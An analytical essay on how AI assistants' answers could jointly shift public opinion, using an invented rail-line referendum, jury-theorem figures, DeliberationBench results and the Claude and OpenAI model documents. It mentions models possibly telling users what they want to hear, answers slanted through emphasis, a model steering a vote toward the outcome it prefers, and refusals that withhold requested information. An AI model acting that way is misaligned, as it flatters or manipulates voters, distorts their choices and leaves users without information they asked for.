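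About 44% of the people who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on US political questions and 1.30 points on questions about how AI chatbots should behave, which made up half of the topics. These averages measure the size of each change but not its direction, so they don't show how far opinion moved overall. They also include some noise, because people who answer the same question twice don't always give the same rating.

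The researchers measured the joint shift as the average change in opinion on each proposal, so increases and decreases cancelled out. Proposals that gained support in the chatbot conversations tended to be those that had gained support in earlier deliberative polls. The match was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01), so a match this strong would rarely occur by chance. The travel group showed no match, which suggests that discussing the policy caused it. But a low p-value doesn't mean that the match was close, and opinion on particular proposals could have moved in opposite directions.

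Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences between the six models. The topic of emissions targets initially seemed to be an exception (p = 0.01), but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for the number of tests. If the 12 tests were independent, there would be an 11% chance of at least one result that low by luck.

This is weak evidence that the models have the same influence. Each model discussed each topic with about 43 people on average. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.6 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect of Kalla's open conversation. If one of the six models had a half-point slant like the one in the referendum example, this experiment would almost certainly fail to detect it.

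### Why compare chatbots with deliberative polls?

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it properly. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, then give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the survey again. Hewitt and colleagues used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants in total.

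Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, argue that an AI should influence a user much as taking part in a deliberative poll on that topic would. People who disagree about a policy might still agree on a fair way to think it over. Participants in these polls learn facts and hear objections that they might otherwise miss, and they plausibly change their minds because they recognise good reasons to.

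The standard depends on opinion changes in deliberative polls coming mainly from information, reflection and discussion. If they came from a slanted briefing or the loudest participant, a match would not be reassuring. The researchers accept that someone has to decide what goes into the briefing and that nobody can do this with complete neutrality. The polls' organisers therefore face some of the same choices of emphasis as an AI company.

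Suppose a deliberative poll on the rail lines would increase support for them by three points. An assistant's slant towards Yes would move voters in the same direction, so the benchmark would count it in the assistant's favour, even if the slant came only from putting the case for Yes first. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model might move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or a one-sided story. They recommend using their benchmark alongside tests of whether a model makes people's beliefs more accurate and represents different viewpoints fairly.

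The researchers also don't want companies to train models to match the polls as closely as possible. A chatbot might have a better influence than a poll, for instance by supplying information that the poll's participants lacked. The researchers treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and would be especially concerned about one that benefits the company behind the model. Old polls can also become misleading, so the researchers left out immigration, where the relevant information had changed too much. All their data came from the United States.

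The chatbot conversations differed most clearly from the original polls in their effect on disagreement. In the polls, the standard deviation of people's ratings fell by 0.13 points, and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points. After the chatbot conversations, the standard deviation rose by 0.11 points on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The gap between the parties hardly changed.

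Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this explanation. The increase in spread also wasn't significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Either way, there was no sign that a short conversation makes people's opinions more alike, which is the worry about belief homogenization.

### True answers and false beliefs

A mismatch with a deliberative poll suggests that a shift in opinion may be harmful, but it doesn't show what the harm is. The most obvious possible harm is that people end up with less accurate beliefs. Researchers can test for this by asking factual questions before and after a conversation.

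Accurate answers can fail this test. Suppose the assistant tells a homeowner that the rail lines would save commuters 12 minutes per trip and raise her property tax by 0.1% of her home's assessed value. If her home is assessed at $400,000, she would pay $400 more a year. She may guess that 0.1% is about $50, and so understand the benefit but greatly underestimate the cost. She would have been better informed if the assistant had also given the cost in dollars.

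If the answers are balanced and accurate, this test will usually show no harm and may well show a benefit. But it covers only part of what a slant can change. Two voters who agree about the 12 minutes and the $400 can still vote differently because one cares more about commuters and the other about homeowners. The assistant's emphasis can shift how much weight people give to each group without anyone believing anything false.

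### Influence that bypasses reasoning

A shift might instead be harmful because it bypasses people's own reasoning. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to avoid that process. The slant in the referendum example doesn't fit neatly into either category. A voter who leans towards Yes because she read that side first is responding to the order of the arguments, which isn't a reason to vote Yes, but nobody has deceived her.

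Even a balanced answer has to put one side first. If the assistant put Yes first in exactly half of its answers, the order could still influence individual users, but the effects would roughly cancel out in the vote count. This would remove the combined shift, but no single answer would be less likely to bypass someone's reasoning. Critics therefore have a good objection to a consistent lean, because it can move the whole electorate in one direction for no reason that a voter would accept. The objection doesn't apply if the same number of votes changed because users learned something relevant.

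It is hard to tell the two apart in practice. Researchers could tell users how the assistant had arranged its answer and ask whether they stood by their opinion. But in the autocomplete study that Scientific American described, warning people about the bias didn't reduce its effect. A user may sincerely stand by an opinion without knowing how much of it came from the order of the arguments.

### One company's share of the influence

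Some people might object to the assistant's influence even if its answers were accurate, balanced and well reasoned, because so much of that influence comes from one company. Mid-20th-century television is a precedent. According to Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026), high production costs and a limited broadcast spectrum restricted competition. But television, unlike an assistant's private conversations, was open to public criticism.

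A large share of influence isn't always undue. If the assistant tells two million people that the rail lines are full, and any competent newspaper would have told them the same, it makes little difference which source they used. The objection is stronger when the influence depends on the company's own choices. If there are ten good arguments about the rail lines and the assistant usually mentions the same six, another assistant could be just as accurate and balanced with a different six, and might move voters the other way.

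This objection applies even if the assistant currently has no lean, because the company could introduce one later and few people would notice. The objection is then to the company's power over the vote rather than to a shift that has already happened. Shrader-Frechette proposes counting an increased risk of harm as a harm, which would make the company's power a harm too, though perhaps a small one if outsiders regularly compare large samples of the assistant's answers.

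### More accurate voters and a less accurate majority

A group can also suffer if its members stop judging independently, even if each of them becomes more accurate. The best-known explanation is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) states it for an odd number of people who vote independently on two options, one of which is correct. Each person has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above 50%. The majority's chance of being right then increases with the size of the group and approaches 100%.

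Suppose 1,001 voters are each right 55% of the time. On average, about 551 of them choose the correct option. Individual mistakes largely cancel out, so the number rarely falls as low as 500, and the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. Now suppose they all follow one assistant that is right 80% of the time. Each voter is much more accurate than before, but they are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right only 80% of the time.

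The group loses accuracy even if people follow the assistant only occasionally. In a standard model that Karge discusses, each voter copies an opinion leader with a fixed probability and otherwise relies on their own judgement. The table applies this model with the assistant as the opinion leader.

| Chance that a voter follows the assistant | Each voter is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
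| 0% | 55% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 56.3% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

All of the loss occurs when the assistant is wrong. If voters follow it 20% of the time, each voter is then right only if she relies on her own judgement and that judgement is correct. The chance of this is 80% × 55%, or 44%, so the majority usually chooses the wrong option.

The majority can reliably outvote the assistant's mistakes only if that chance stays above 50%, which requires voters to follow the assistant less than about 9.1% of the time. Karge gives the general limit as Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ is a voter's own chance of being right minus her chance of being wrong (here, 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10).

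No voter can solve the problem alone. If the other thousand follow the assistant, a voter who goes back to her own judgement becomes less accurate and doesn't change the result. Even if 800 people did the same, the remaining 201 would nearly always be enough to make the majority wrong when the assistant is wrong, so the majority would still be right only about 80% of the time.

The referendum example involves much less copying. If one user in 100 simply followed the assistant's lean, we would expect support for Yes among users to rise from 50% to 50.5%, since half of those followers would have voted Yes anyway. They would number only 20,000, or 0.2% of all voters. If the assistant leaned the wrong way, we would expect them to make the majority choose wrongly only if voters' own judgement was right less than about 50.1% of the time, which would mean a nearly tied vote.

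The jury example also probably overstates how well voters do without an assistant. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence and competence are fundamentally in tension. For example, people who read the same good newspaper may be better informed but share its mistakes. So without an assistant, a majority of real voters might be right much less than 99.9% of the time. And if each of the 1,001 voters were right only 45% of the time, an independent majority would almost always be wrong, and following the assistant would be much better.

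Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in a later version that there must also be a correct option. This is a reasonable assumption when the question is whether the rail lines would reduce travel times, but more doubtful when it is whether homeowners should pay for them.

Using several assistants may help less than it seems, because different models often make the same mistakes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates how much error would remain if a very large number of models voted, each right 80% of the time. With the correlations measured between models from different families, the majority would keep 21% to 90% of a single model's error, so it would be wrong roughly 4% to 18% of the time instead of 20%. Agreement between models can also be more convincing than it should be. In experiments reported in *More Isn't Always Better*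 (2026), people relied more on AI advice when a panel of three AIs agreed.

The same problem can arise outside voting. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied algorithms that screen applicants for jobs and loans, and proved that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for any one of them alone. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) find this kind of objection fairly compelling, but note that a single system can combine many different algorithms and do at least as well as those algorithms used separately. An assistant could similarly combine the judgements of many independent experts. If that made it right 99.9% of the time, the 1,001 voters would lose nothing by following it.

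### Moving people towards expert opinion

There is also evidence that assistants make people better informed. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, asked 1,147 people in the UK to research two of four issues (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy). Some used a chatbot and others a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount, and the chatbot users took 6% to 10% less time. In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, telling the chatbot to be persuasive or to agree with its users didn't detectably change these results.

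Both tools also made people agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, an effect Luettgau and colleagues estimated at 0.23 on their statistical scale. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02, but the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 0.16, so the effect of chatbots could have been considerably larger or smaller than that of search. It is also unclear whether the shift was good or bad, even though people's knowledge increased. The facts they learned may have supported progressive policies on these issues, or the chatbots and the search results may both have had a progressive slant.

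The philosopher Dan Williams goes further in a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes his argument that social media shifted power from experts towards the public's beliefs and biases. Williams thinks language models do the opposite, and calls them a "technocratising" force. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews's argument that language models bring people's views of reality closer together, whereas social media drove them apart. Williams also expects the models to be more persuasive than human experts, partly because they can draw on encyclopaedic knowledge to answer each person's questions.

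There are technical reasons to expect AI answers to be close to expert opinion. Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* explains that the later stages of training tend to favour one safe, helpful reply over many other plausible ones. Many assistants also search for papers, reports and news articles and base their answers on what they find.

If Williams is right, many shifts in opinion will come from people being given reasons, and will make their beliefs more accurate. That would answer two of the objections to a joint shift, but not the concerns about one company's influence or the loss of independent judgement. Hvylya reports that Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago to gather facts and explain them to the public. Those bureaus would have been public-minded institutions, whereas private companies control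 the chatbots.

Expert opinion also can't settle every question on a ballot. Transport experts can estimate how many people will use the rail lines and how much the lines will cost, but they have no special authority on how much homeowners should pay to save other people time.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper by political scientists, questions whether AI will have such large effects. It predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits and that durably changing public opinion on a large scale will be difficult. That would limit both the benefits Williams hopes for and the harms others fear.

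### Compared with what?

A shift is a harm in the plain sense only if it leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been, so the size of the harm depends on what would have happened instead. Suppose the half point in the referendum example is the difference between asking the assistant and not looking anything up. The table adds invented figures for two other possibilities.

| What users do instead | Chance of voting Yes | Extra Yes votes due to the slanted assistant |
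|---|---|---|
| Look nothing up | 50.0% | 10,000 |
| Use a search engine | 50.4% | 2,000 |
| Ask an assistant without the slant | 50.2% | 6,000 |

In every row, the assistant is the same and its users have a 50.5% chance of voting Yes. Yet someone could truthfully say it added 10,000, 2,000 or 6,000 votes, depending on the row.

Comparing the assistant with looking nothing up counts everything users learned as part of the assistant's influence. DeliberationBench makes a similar comparison, because its control group talked about travel. It therefore can't show whether ten minutes with a chatbot changes people's opinions more than ten minutes with a newspaper would.

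A search engine is a better comparison for judging whether the spread of assistants has changed politics, since many users would otherwise have searched the web. But AI is becoming harder to compare with search because, as Luettgau and colleagues point out, most search engines now offer AI features, such as summaries of the results. A search engine can also have a slant. In the table, the search engine moves voters almost as far as the assistant does, but this wouldn't make the assistant's slant acceptable.

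The best way to judge the company is to compare its assistant with one it could have trained instead. In the table, an assistant without the slant still raises the chance of a Yes vote by 0.2 points because its users learn something about the rail lines. It would be odd to blame the company for that. The other 0.3 points come from the slant, which the company could have removed.

Comparing the assistant with a rival company's would be a poor substitute for this comparison. If every popular assistant leaned towards Yes by the same amount, users who switched would be no better off, and each company could claim that its own slant made no difference. Each of Parfit's two gunmen could make the same excuse. The problem may be realistic, since Hewitt and colleagues cite earlier research showing that different models' political biases are highly correlated. It also raises the question of how the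 companies would share responsibility.

There are many fair ways to describe the rail lines, so it is also unclear what an assistant without a slant would say. A company could train several versions that both the Yes and No campaigns accepted as balanced, then test how far each one moved voters. If the current assistant moved voters further towards Yes than any of these versions did, that would be good evidence of a slant. If its effect fell within their range, the company could reasonably reply that its critics preferred a different balanced answer. But detecting a half-point difference between two versions would take a very large experiment.

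## Claude's constitution and the judging of answers as a policy

Comparing an assistant with one the company could have trained instead is a way of judging its policy for answering, not any particular answer. Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to think about some of its answers this way. The request is in Claude's constitution, a long public document that describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude and that the company uses in training.

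Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) point out in *Claude's Constitution* that people with many different intentions and needs send Claude messages, so its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". They suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and look for the best way to respond to all of them.

Anthropic also warns in Claude's constitution that, because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could have an "outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to keep all its views to itself, but it does want Claude to help people reason well and to avoid making them too dependent on AI or too alike in their opinions.

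Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and doesn't seem to have replaced it since. The online version still had the same preface in late November.

The constitution uses the 1,000-user exercise in a discussion of misuse, but the warning comes from a discussion of honesty and independent thinking. The exercise may not work for judging influence, even if it works for judging misuse.

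### From dangerous gases to rail lines

If 1,000 people ask Claude which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, most are probably curious or trying to stay safe. The information is also easy to find, so Claude can reasonably tell them what not to mix. It should be more hesitant if they ask for detailed instructions for making such a gas. Askell and colleagues think some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million could do harm with the answer, and that others are safe enough to accept even if most of the people asking have bad intentions.

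In cases like these, each user who misuses the answer does harm separately, so only the proportions matter. If one user in 1,000 would misuse it, about 2,000 out of two million would. But the number who benefited would grow by the same factor, so the best policy wouldn't change.

Some of the possible harm in the referendum example works the same way. Among 1,000 users, the slant would produce about five extra Yes votes, with roughly a 2 in 100,000 chance of changing the result of an even race. With two million users, that chance is 2,000 times higher, at about 4%, but the number of people who learn something useful is also 2,000 times higher.

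The loss of independent judgement is different because it depends on how much of the public relies on the assistant. In the jury example, the majority could reliably outvote the assistant's mistakes only if voters followed it less than about 9.1% of the time. Even if a thousand users always followed the assistant, they couldn't stop an electorate of ten million from reliably outvoting its mistakes. To judge this kind of harm, the model would have to consider how many people use it, rather than a representative thousand.

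The exercise can also mislead if the model looks for one best response and gives it to everyone. Suppose that reading the case for Yes first, rather than the case for No, makes a user one percentage point more likely to vote Yes (this figure is also invented). Either order is acceptable in a single answer, but the model would shift the vote most by always using the same order.

| Share of answers that put Yes first | Extra Yes votes compared with an even mix |
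|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 |
| 55% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 0% | −10,000 |

So the exercise carries over to influence only if the policy can be a mixture of responses.

Other parts of the document don't clearly rule out the slant. Askell and colleagues want Claude never to try to create a false impression, even through true statements or selective emphasis. That would forbid a deliberate slant, but nobody in the referendum example is trying to mislead anyone. The warning about influence comes closer to ruling the slant out, but it concerns Claude's own views. The edits to posts about atheism showed that a slant needn't match the views a model expresses.

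### Who acts?

In Parfit's example, a thousand torturers each decide to press a button once. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, thinks the puzzle is much harder when different people perform the acts than when one person repeats them. Even if a short Sunday drive does too little harm to notice, a critic can object to a year of the same person's driving. The critic can't find such a pattern in any one torturer's conduct. Whether an assistant's answers are more like the drives or the button presses depends on whether one agent gives them all or many agents give one each.

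If each conversation counts as a separate agent, there are two million agents and the problem of many hands is at its worst, since none has any information about the others. But conversations are less independent than torturers, one of whom can stay at home while the other 999 go to work, because the same training shapes every conversation. A model that concludes in one conversation that it should give the cost in dollars will probably do the same in many others, which is a good reason to think of its choices as policies.

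If the model is the agent, the problem of many hands disappears, because a single agent gave every answer. Askell and colleagues hope that Claude will be a good and wise agent, so they presumably think it can act well or badly. But a model that sees one conversation at a time can't notice a lean across thousands of conversations, and blaming the model could shield the people who can notice it from blame.

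*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author, described in 1996. They are the spread of responsibility across many people ("many hands"), the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable, the use of computers as scapegoats, and companies' refusal to accept liability for software they own. A company could use all four to avoid responsibility for a slant in its model's answers, replying that hundreds of people trained the model, that some bias is inevitable, that the model chose the words, and that the terms of service exclude liability.

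The developer is the best candidate to hold responsible for the answers' combined effect, because it can ask its model the same question a thousand times, compare the answers and change the training. Critics can object to the developer's policy as a whole without knowing which answer changed a vote.

The problem of many hands also arises inside the company, where perhaps no engineer or rater did anything faulty enough to deserve blame. Cooper and colleagues suggest combining blame with the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea of accountability, in which someone must explain themselves to a forum that can question and perhaps penalize them. This person needn't have caused the harm directly. They may be accountable because they hold a senior position or can explain what happened. A company could make one executive answer to an election regulator for political slant, even if nobody found out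 which training decision produced it.

Businesses that build products on Claude complicate this, because Claude's constitution lets them turn off its default of giving balanced perspectives, for example in an app for debate practice. If a voter information app turned it off and its answers leaned towards Yes, Claude's developer and the app's owner could each blame the other.

The problem also returns if several developers' models lean the same way, which Hewitt and colleagues' comparison of six models couldn't rule out. Suppose five companies share the two million users equally, and each company's slant switches 2,000 votes from No to Yes. No would have won by 12,000 votes without the slants, but Yes wins by 8,000. If one company had removed its slant, Yes would still have won by 4,000. If two had, the vote would have been tied and the measure would have failed. So each company can truthfully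 say that its own slant didn't change the result.

But five companies are easier to deal with than a thousand torturers, because each company shifts thousands of votes, the companies can talk to one another, and a regulator can give them all the same rule.

Askell and colleagues use the phrase "many hands" for a situation in which large numbers protect people. Illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens, and could be stopped if enough of these people refused. AI could remove this check by doing their work, so Claude should think of itself as one or more of these hands and refuse to help with such seizures. The referendum involves the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Responsibility for two million answers is easier to establish when they all come from one model, but many of the leans would have cancelled out if thousands of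 librarians had given the answers.

### Taking part in a harm

If no single company's slant changed the result, perhaps the wrong lies in taking part. As Nefsky explains, Christopher Kutz holds that everyone who takes part in a joint action is one of its authors, and is accountable for its consequences whether or not they intended them. His account of common projects applies better within one company than between rivals. Engineers and raters at an AI company share the project of building the assistant, so each is accountable for the slant.

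Like the picnicker who only fetched the drinks, a rater can be accountable in this sense without having done anything wrong, and may owe some response, such as helping to correct the slant.

Rival companies have no common project, so Kutz would class their joint effect as an unstructured harm, like pollution from traffic. Nefsky suggests extending Kutz's account to such cases, because people who didn't cause a harm together can still work together to prevent it. The companies could agree to test their assistants for slant, and each would then have a role in preventing the harm.

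Fairness might explain why each company should do its part. The philosopher Garrett Cullity argues that when a group ought to prevent a harm and some members are working on it, it is unfair for the others to leave the work to them. If four companies pay for testing and retraining, the fifth should too. But Nefsky points out that fairness gives nobody a reason to start, because five companies that all ignored the slant would be treating one another fairly.

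Her main objection is that neither fairness nor taking part can be a reason for an act that does nothing useful. In her example, several people have to push a car up a hill, and one of them, Small, has the muscles of a two-year-old. If he pushes, the car goes no faster and the others have no less work to do, so pushing can't be his fair share of the work. For the same reason, it is unclear why turning a dial counts as taking part in torture if it adds nothing to the victim's pain.

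Nefsky argues that a useless contribution can't be justified just as a way to express support for the cause, because wearing a T-shirt with a slogan would do so just as well. A justification has to explain why people should do the specific thing that would help if enough of them did it. She thinks this requires showing that an act can help to bring about a result even when the result would have been the same without it.

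A company that corrects its slant is less like Small than a single conversation is. The correction reduces the winning margin by 4,000 votes, which brings the result closer to fair even if Yes still wins. One balanced answer does far less, although it has a tiny chance of deciding the vote.

Spiekermann offers one way to explain how an act can matter together with others. He thinks it is a mistake to assess an act while treating everyone else's acts as fixed. Suppose a torture victim never notices one extra button press but always notices two. Each press then belongs to many pairs that would noticeably hurt the victim. On his proposal, which he presents only as a sketch, a press adds to the expected harm if the other press in such a pair might or might not happen. If 999 torturers have already pressed their buttons, all the other presses are settled, and he thinks it is permissible for the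 last torturer to press hers too, though Parfit disagreed about such cases.

In the referendum case, the equivalent of noticeable pain could be a changed result. By the evening before the vote, the assistant has already given most of its slanted answers, and like the 999 button presses, they can't be undone. When the company was deciding whether to test for slant, all of those answers could still be changed. Spiekermann's reasoning therefore counts much more clearly against the company's decision than against the last few answers.

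### A duty about the pattern

Immanuel Kant distinguished perfect duties, which apply on every occasion, from imperfect ones, which leave some choice about when and how to fulfil them. Not making false promises is a perfect duty, while helping people in need is an imperfect one because nobody has to take every opportunity to help. Some philosophers think duties to avoid collective harms are also imperfect, as Nefsky suggested in her example of Ms. Green and Ms. Lavish.

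On this view, an answer that puts Yes first can be acceptable both before and after the company corrects the slant. The company failed in its duty because too many answers put Yes first, even though nothing was wrong with this one.

But the duty has to fall on someone who can keep track of the pattern. Ms. Lavish knows how often she drives her SUV, but a single conversation doesn't show whether the assistant has put Yes first too often that week. If the assistant used its freedom to put Yes first in every conversation, the pattern would be as slanted as possible. The developer must therefore keep count, or give the assistant a procedure that makes counting less important, such as choosing the order at random.

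Developers also need less leeway than Ms. Green, since balancing the order of some arguments takes them little effort. So it is reasonable to leave individual answers unrestricted but set fairly strict limits on their combined effect.

A balanced total isn't enough, however. An assistant could give a million users a one-sided case for Yes and another million a one-sided case for No. The effects on the total might cancel out, but every user would have received a misleading answer. A duty about the overall pattern of answers must therefore supplement the ordinary standards for each answer.

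### The person who asked

Judging answers as a policy could serve individual users less well. Suppose a retired homeowner who rarely travels asks how the measure would affect her. The most useful answer would focus on the extra $400 a year she would pay in property tax. If most people who ask are in her position, the most useful answers will lean towards No overall. A company that insisted on equal emphasis across all its answers would have to tell her less about what matters to her.

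Claude's constitution avoids some of this problem by asking for the best response to everyone who might plausibly send a message in a given context. A user's circumstances are part of that context, so when a retired homeowner asks, the model should imagine 1,000 retired homeowners, not 1,000 average voters. The company can also account for context in its tests by checking whether the assistant is as frank with commuters about the benefits as it is with homeowners about the tax.

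The conflict is sharper when the facts favour one side. If engineers discovered that the lines would cost twice as much as the government had said, telling two million users might change the result, but that would be a bad reason to withhold the cost. Stray (2025) explains in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that if a company trained a model to have no effect on how people vote, the model would try to stop users from changing their minds, perhaps by hiding information or lying. The training would penalise changes made for good reasons as much as those made for bad ones.

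The policy view is easier to defend as a way of choosing between answers that serve the user equally well. The homeowner loses nothing if the assistant chooses at random which side comes first, and she gains if it gives the cost in dollars instead of as a percentage. A company could remove much of the slant in the referendum example with changes like these.

Refusing to discuss the measure wouldn't be neutral either. On the invented figures used earlier to compare alternatives, a refusal by an assistant without the slant would cause Yes to lose 4,000 votes if its users looked nothing up, and to gain 4,000 if they all used a search engine instead. Refusing would also deny people information they had asked for, and Askell and colleagues tell Claude never to see an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

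### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. Its five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A company that has measured a slant can foresee its joint effect, so this could apply to the referendum if the "actions" include all two million answers together and not just each one separately.

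Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against a model that privately decides what a user really wants or "what future society should choose". This limit on policy reasoning is useful because a model that considers its effect on two million voters might try to steer the vote towards the result it thinks is best. It would be safer for the model to aim for fair answers and leave the result to the voters.

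Mowshowitz thinks the Spec relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic puts more emphasis on character. Rules are useful against a slant because outsiders can check them across many answers, whereas good judgement adapts better to someone like the retired homeowner. He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases, which include a slant that no single answer reveals.

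Newsroom America reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains the models, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work. This fairly clear division of control helps with the problem of many hands, because a slant that comes from training is OpenAI's responsibility and one that comes from an app's instructions is mainly the developer's. But documents like Claude's constitution describe what companies want, and Askell and colleagues accept that Claude may not always behave as theirs describes.

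### What companies can do

Every answer has some influence, so a company needs a standard of fairness that allows for it. Stray proposes "maximum equal approval". Researchers would ask people on each side of a dispute whether an answer fairly includes their view among others. The best answer is the one with the highest approval rate among those that all sides approve equally.

Suppose 85% of Yes supporters approve of an answer that dwells on commuters, but only 40% of No supporters do. A fuller account of both cases gets 65% approval from each side, and a bare link to the text of the measure gets 30%. Stray's method would choose the fuller account.

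The idea comes from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which aims for descriptions of a dispute that the main participants accept as fair to their views. It doesn't assume that both sides are equally right, and a fair answer can still change people's minds. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several models made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. He doesn't think this shows bias by itself, because the models might have persuaded people either with good arguments or by leaving out important ones.

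On bitterly disputed questions, even the best answer may satisfy few people. Stray asked a small Llama model whether the war in Gaza was a genocide, and he suggests that perhaps only 20% of each side would approve of the best possible answer to that question. Someone also has to decide which sides count. Stray would include any position that many people hold, or perhaps one that affects many people, and would give small groups the same weight as large ones. In the referendum, that might mean adding people who would rather spend the money on buses. Undecided voters would have no say in whether an answer was fair, although a slanted answer could probably sway them most easily.

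The survey's main weakness for this purpose is that it assesses one answer at a time. An answer that puts Yes first and the same answer with No first might each get 65% approval from both sides. Every answer would then pass, even if the assistant put Yes first far more often.

The assistant could also keep its opinions to itself. Askell and colleagues want Claude to provide balanced information but, like most professionals who deal with the public, to avoid volunteering political opinions by default. This prevents the most obvious kind of influence, but answers can still lean in what they emphasize. In the ChatGPT audit, answers leaned slightly even though outright recommendations were very rare. Making answers vaguer would be a poor solution, because Askell and colleagues regard deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy as dishonest.

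Varying the answers works well for choices with no right answer, such as which side comes first. The assistant could also vary its selection of arguments. If there are ten good ones and room for six, each could appear in 60% of answers, and the public as a whole would hear all ten. But some users would then miss the most important argument, so it would be better to include the strongest few every time and vary the rest. The facts, such as the cost of the lines, shouldn't vary.

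Random variation removes only the slants that someone has thought of, so the company also needs to measure its assistant's answers. It could ask the assistant about the rail lines thousands of times and count how often each side comes first, how many arguments each side gets, and which figures appear as percentages. About 780 answers would give it an 80% chance of detecting that Yes came first 55% of the time. Detecting a share of 51% with the same chance would take about 19,600 answers. Looking for anything smaller would have little point, since a share of 51% would add only 200 Yes votes under the one-point assumption about order.

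Test questions could miss a slant that appears only in real use, for example when the assistant remembers a user's earlier conversations. The company would also have to sample real conversations, with privacy safeguards, or recruit volunteers, as the ChatGPT audit did.

Askell and colleagues write that Claude may be manipulating someone if it is influencing them in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about. A company could apply the same test to its answering policy by publishing its measurements before the vote. Users could then allow for any lean, and the No campaign could object while there was still time to correct it.

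## Whether a wrong needs an identifiable wronged person

If a company's own measurements show that its assistant leaned towards Yes, the No campaign can object. The company might reply that the campaign can't name anyone the lean has wronged. This reply is hard to assess because people speak of harm without an identifiable victim in three different situations.

Sometimes an act affects particular people, but nobody can tell which ones. If fumes from a factory cause ten extra cases of cancer in a city, nothing distinguishes those ten patients from the others. Sometimes an act slightly raises everyone's risk. An airline that skips a safety check endangers every passenger, even if the plane lands safely. Sometimes a group is worse off although none of its members is. If most of an orchestra's players switched to the violin and played it as well as their old instruments, the orchestra would be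 worse even though every player was as good as before.

The referendum example can fit any of these descriptions, depending on how the votes changed. If each slanted answer either changed a vote or did nothing, then 10,000 particular people voted Yes because of the slant. About a million of the assistant's users would have voted Yes anyway, so a user who voted Yes has about a 1 in 101 chance of being one of the 10,000.

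If each answer instead made its user slightly more favourable and left the vote partly to chance, all two million users bore the same small risk of voting differently. There may then be no fact about which users would otherwise have voted No, so even someone who knew everything about them couldn't list the 10,000. If the main effect was that everyone heard the same few arguments, the electorate as a whole may know less even though each user knows as much as before.

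A user whose vote changed hasn't necessarily lost anything, and the people who lose most may never have used the assistant. If the slant changed the result, every homeowner now has to pay the tax. A retired homeowner who rarely travels loses $400 a year, and she can be identified from tax records. If Yes would have won anyway, the slant cost her nothing, although it did put her at risk. So the people who have to pay may be easy to name even if it's impossible to name the users whose votes changed.

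### Must a wrong be bad for someone?

The company might go further and argue that an act can't be wrong if it is worse for no one. Parfit discussed this principle in one of his last talks, calling it a narrow person-affecting principle. Step 5 of the no-difference argument applied the same idea to cases in which only one person's well-being is at stake.

Even if the principle is true, it requires only that the act be worse for someone, not that anybody know who. The factory's act was worse for ten patients, even if nobody can identify them. The principle therefore gives the company no defence if the slant cost homeowners money, and only a doubtful one if it merely put them at risk.

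Parfit thought the principle was false. In his example, Clare can conceive now and have a child with a disease who will live only to 40, or wait two months and have a child who will live to 80. Most people think she ought to wait. But if she doesn't, it is hard to say for whom her choice is worse, because her child has a life worth living and would never have existed if she had waited. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

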